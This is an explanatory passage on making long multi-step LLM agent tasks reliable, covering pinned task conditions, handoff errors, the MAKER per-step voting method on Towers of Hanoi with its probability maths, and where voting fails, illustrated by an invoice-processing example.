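The manager's conditions belong in a file outside the agent's working record. The program can add them to the record at every stage, much as Chen's constraint pinning puts rules back after compaction. A separate file also preserves them when the program returns the agent to an earlier step. Without it, if the manager mentions at step 13 that stationery prices have fallen, returning the agent to step 5 would erase that information.

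Wang and colleagues judged that written task terms, fixed at the start, could have caught the fault in 67% of their failed runs. Checking the agent's beliefs against the actual system could have caught it in 43%, and requiring a source for every stored fact in 38%. An independent judge that read the evidence the agent had ignored could have caught it in the most runs, 74%. These percentages can't be added together because more than one measure could catch the same fault.

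Dividing a task creates new chances for error at each handoff. In 10 of the 95 runs, the problem began when a managing agent garbled the task or replaced it with a different one when passing it to its team. Each stage should therefore receive the manager's original instruction as well as the previous stage's summary.

### Single steps and voting

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) took this division to its limit. It used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually failed beyond five or six disks when they had to write out the whole solution.

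Their system, called MAKER, handles each move as follows:

1. It gives a fresh model the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move.
2. The model proposes one move and the position that results.
3. The system discards the answer if it is too long or has the wrong format, since such answers are more often wrong.
4. It collects more answers until one has k more votes than any other.
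5. It passes the winning position to the next model.

To see how voting improves accuracy, suppose each answer is right with probability p and all wrong answers are identical. Every sequence of votes that puts the right answer ahead by k has a mirror image, with each vote reversed, that puts the wrong answer ahead by k. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p / (1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. This ratio is the same for every sequence, which makes it the odds that the right answer wins. The chance of getting the step right is therefore

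P(step) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

and the chance of getting s steps right is P(step)ˢ. For p = 0.97, this gives:

| Lead required (k) | One step right | 20 steps right | 100 steps right | Average answers per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 97% | 54% | 5% | 1 |
| 2 | 99.90% | 98% | 91% | 2.1 |
| 3 | 99.997% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 3.2 |

Voting on each step takes a little more than twice the work, but it raises the chance of completing twenty steps without an error from 54% to 98%. The required lead in votes grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even very long tasks need few votes per step.

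Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering, and required a lead of three. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. The model's error rate was on the order of one in a thousand per move. At exactly one in a thousand, the formula gives a 35% chance of a perfect run with a lead of two and a 99.9% chance with a lead of three.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, which wasn't entirely true. Some moves were much harder for the model than others, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding long and badly formatted answers reduced the number of moves where the first two votes were both wrong.

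### What voting can't fix

The puzzle has exactly one right move at each step, and the researchers supplied the strategy. Voting removes independent slips, but it can't correct a misreading that all the voters share. If the right answer is less likely than a particular wrong one, voting makes the result worse. For example, if each vote has a 40% chance of being right and all wrong votes go to the same answer, requiring a two-vote lead lowers the chance of a right result to 31%, and requiring a five-vote lead lowers it to 12%.

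In the invoice run, voting would help with copying quantities at step 3 or filling in bank details at step 15, where an occasional typing error is unlikely to appear in several answers. It would not catch the old price list if every voter at step 9 received that list, because they would all correctly report a match. Letting each voter find its own list might not help either, because if each had a 60% chance of choosing the old one, p would be 0.4 and the right list would usually lose the vote.

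For the cleaning payment, the result of the vote depends on what the voters know. If each receives only the bill, the due date and the late fee, most may vote to schedule the payment. If each also receives the manager's ban, the majority could outvote an occasional model that ignores it. The vote must take place before anyone contacts the bank, and only the payment program should carry out the result, because five voters with access to the bank could make five payments.
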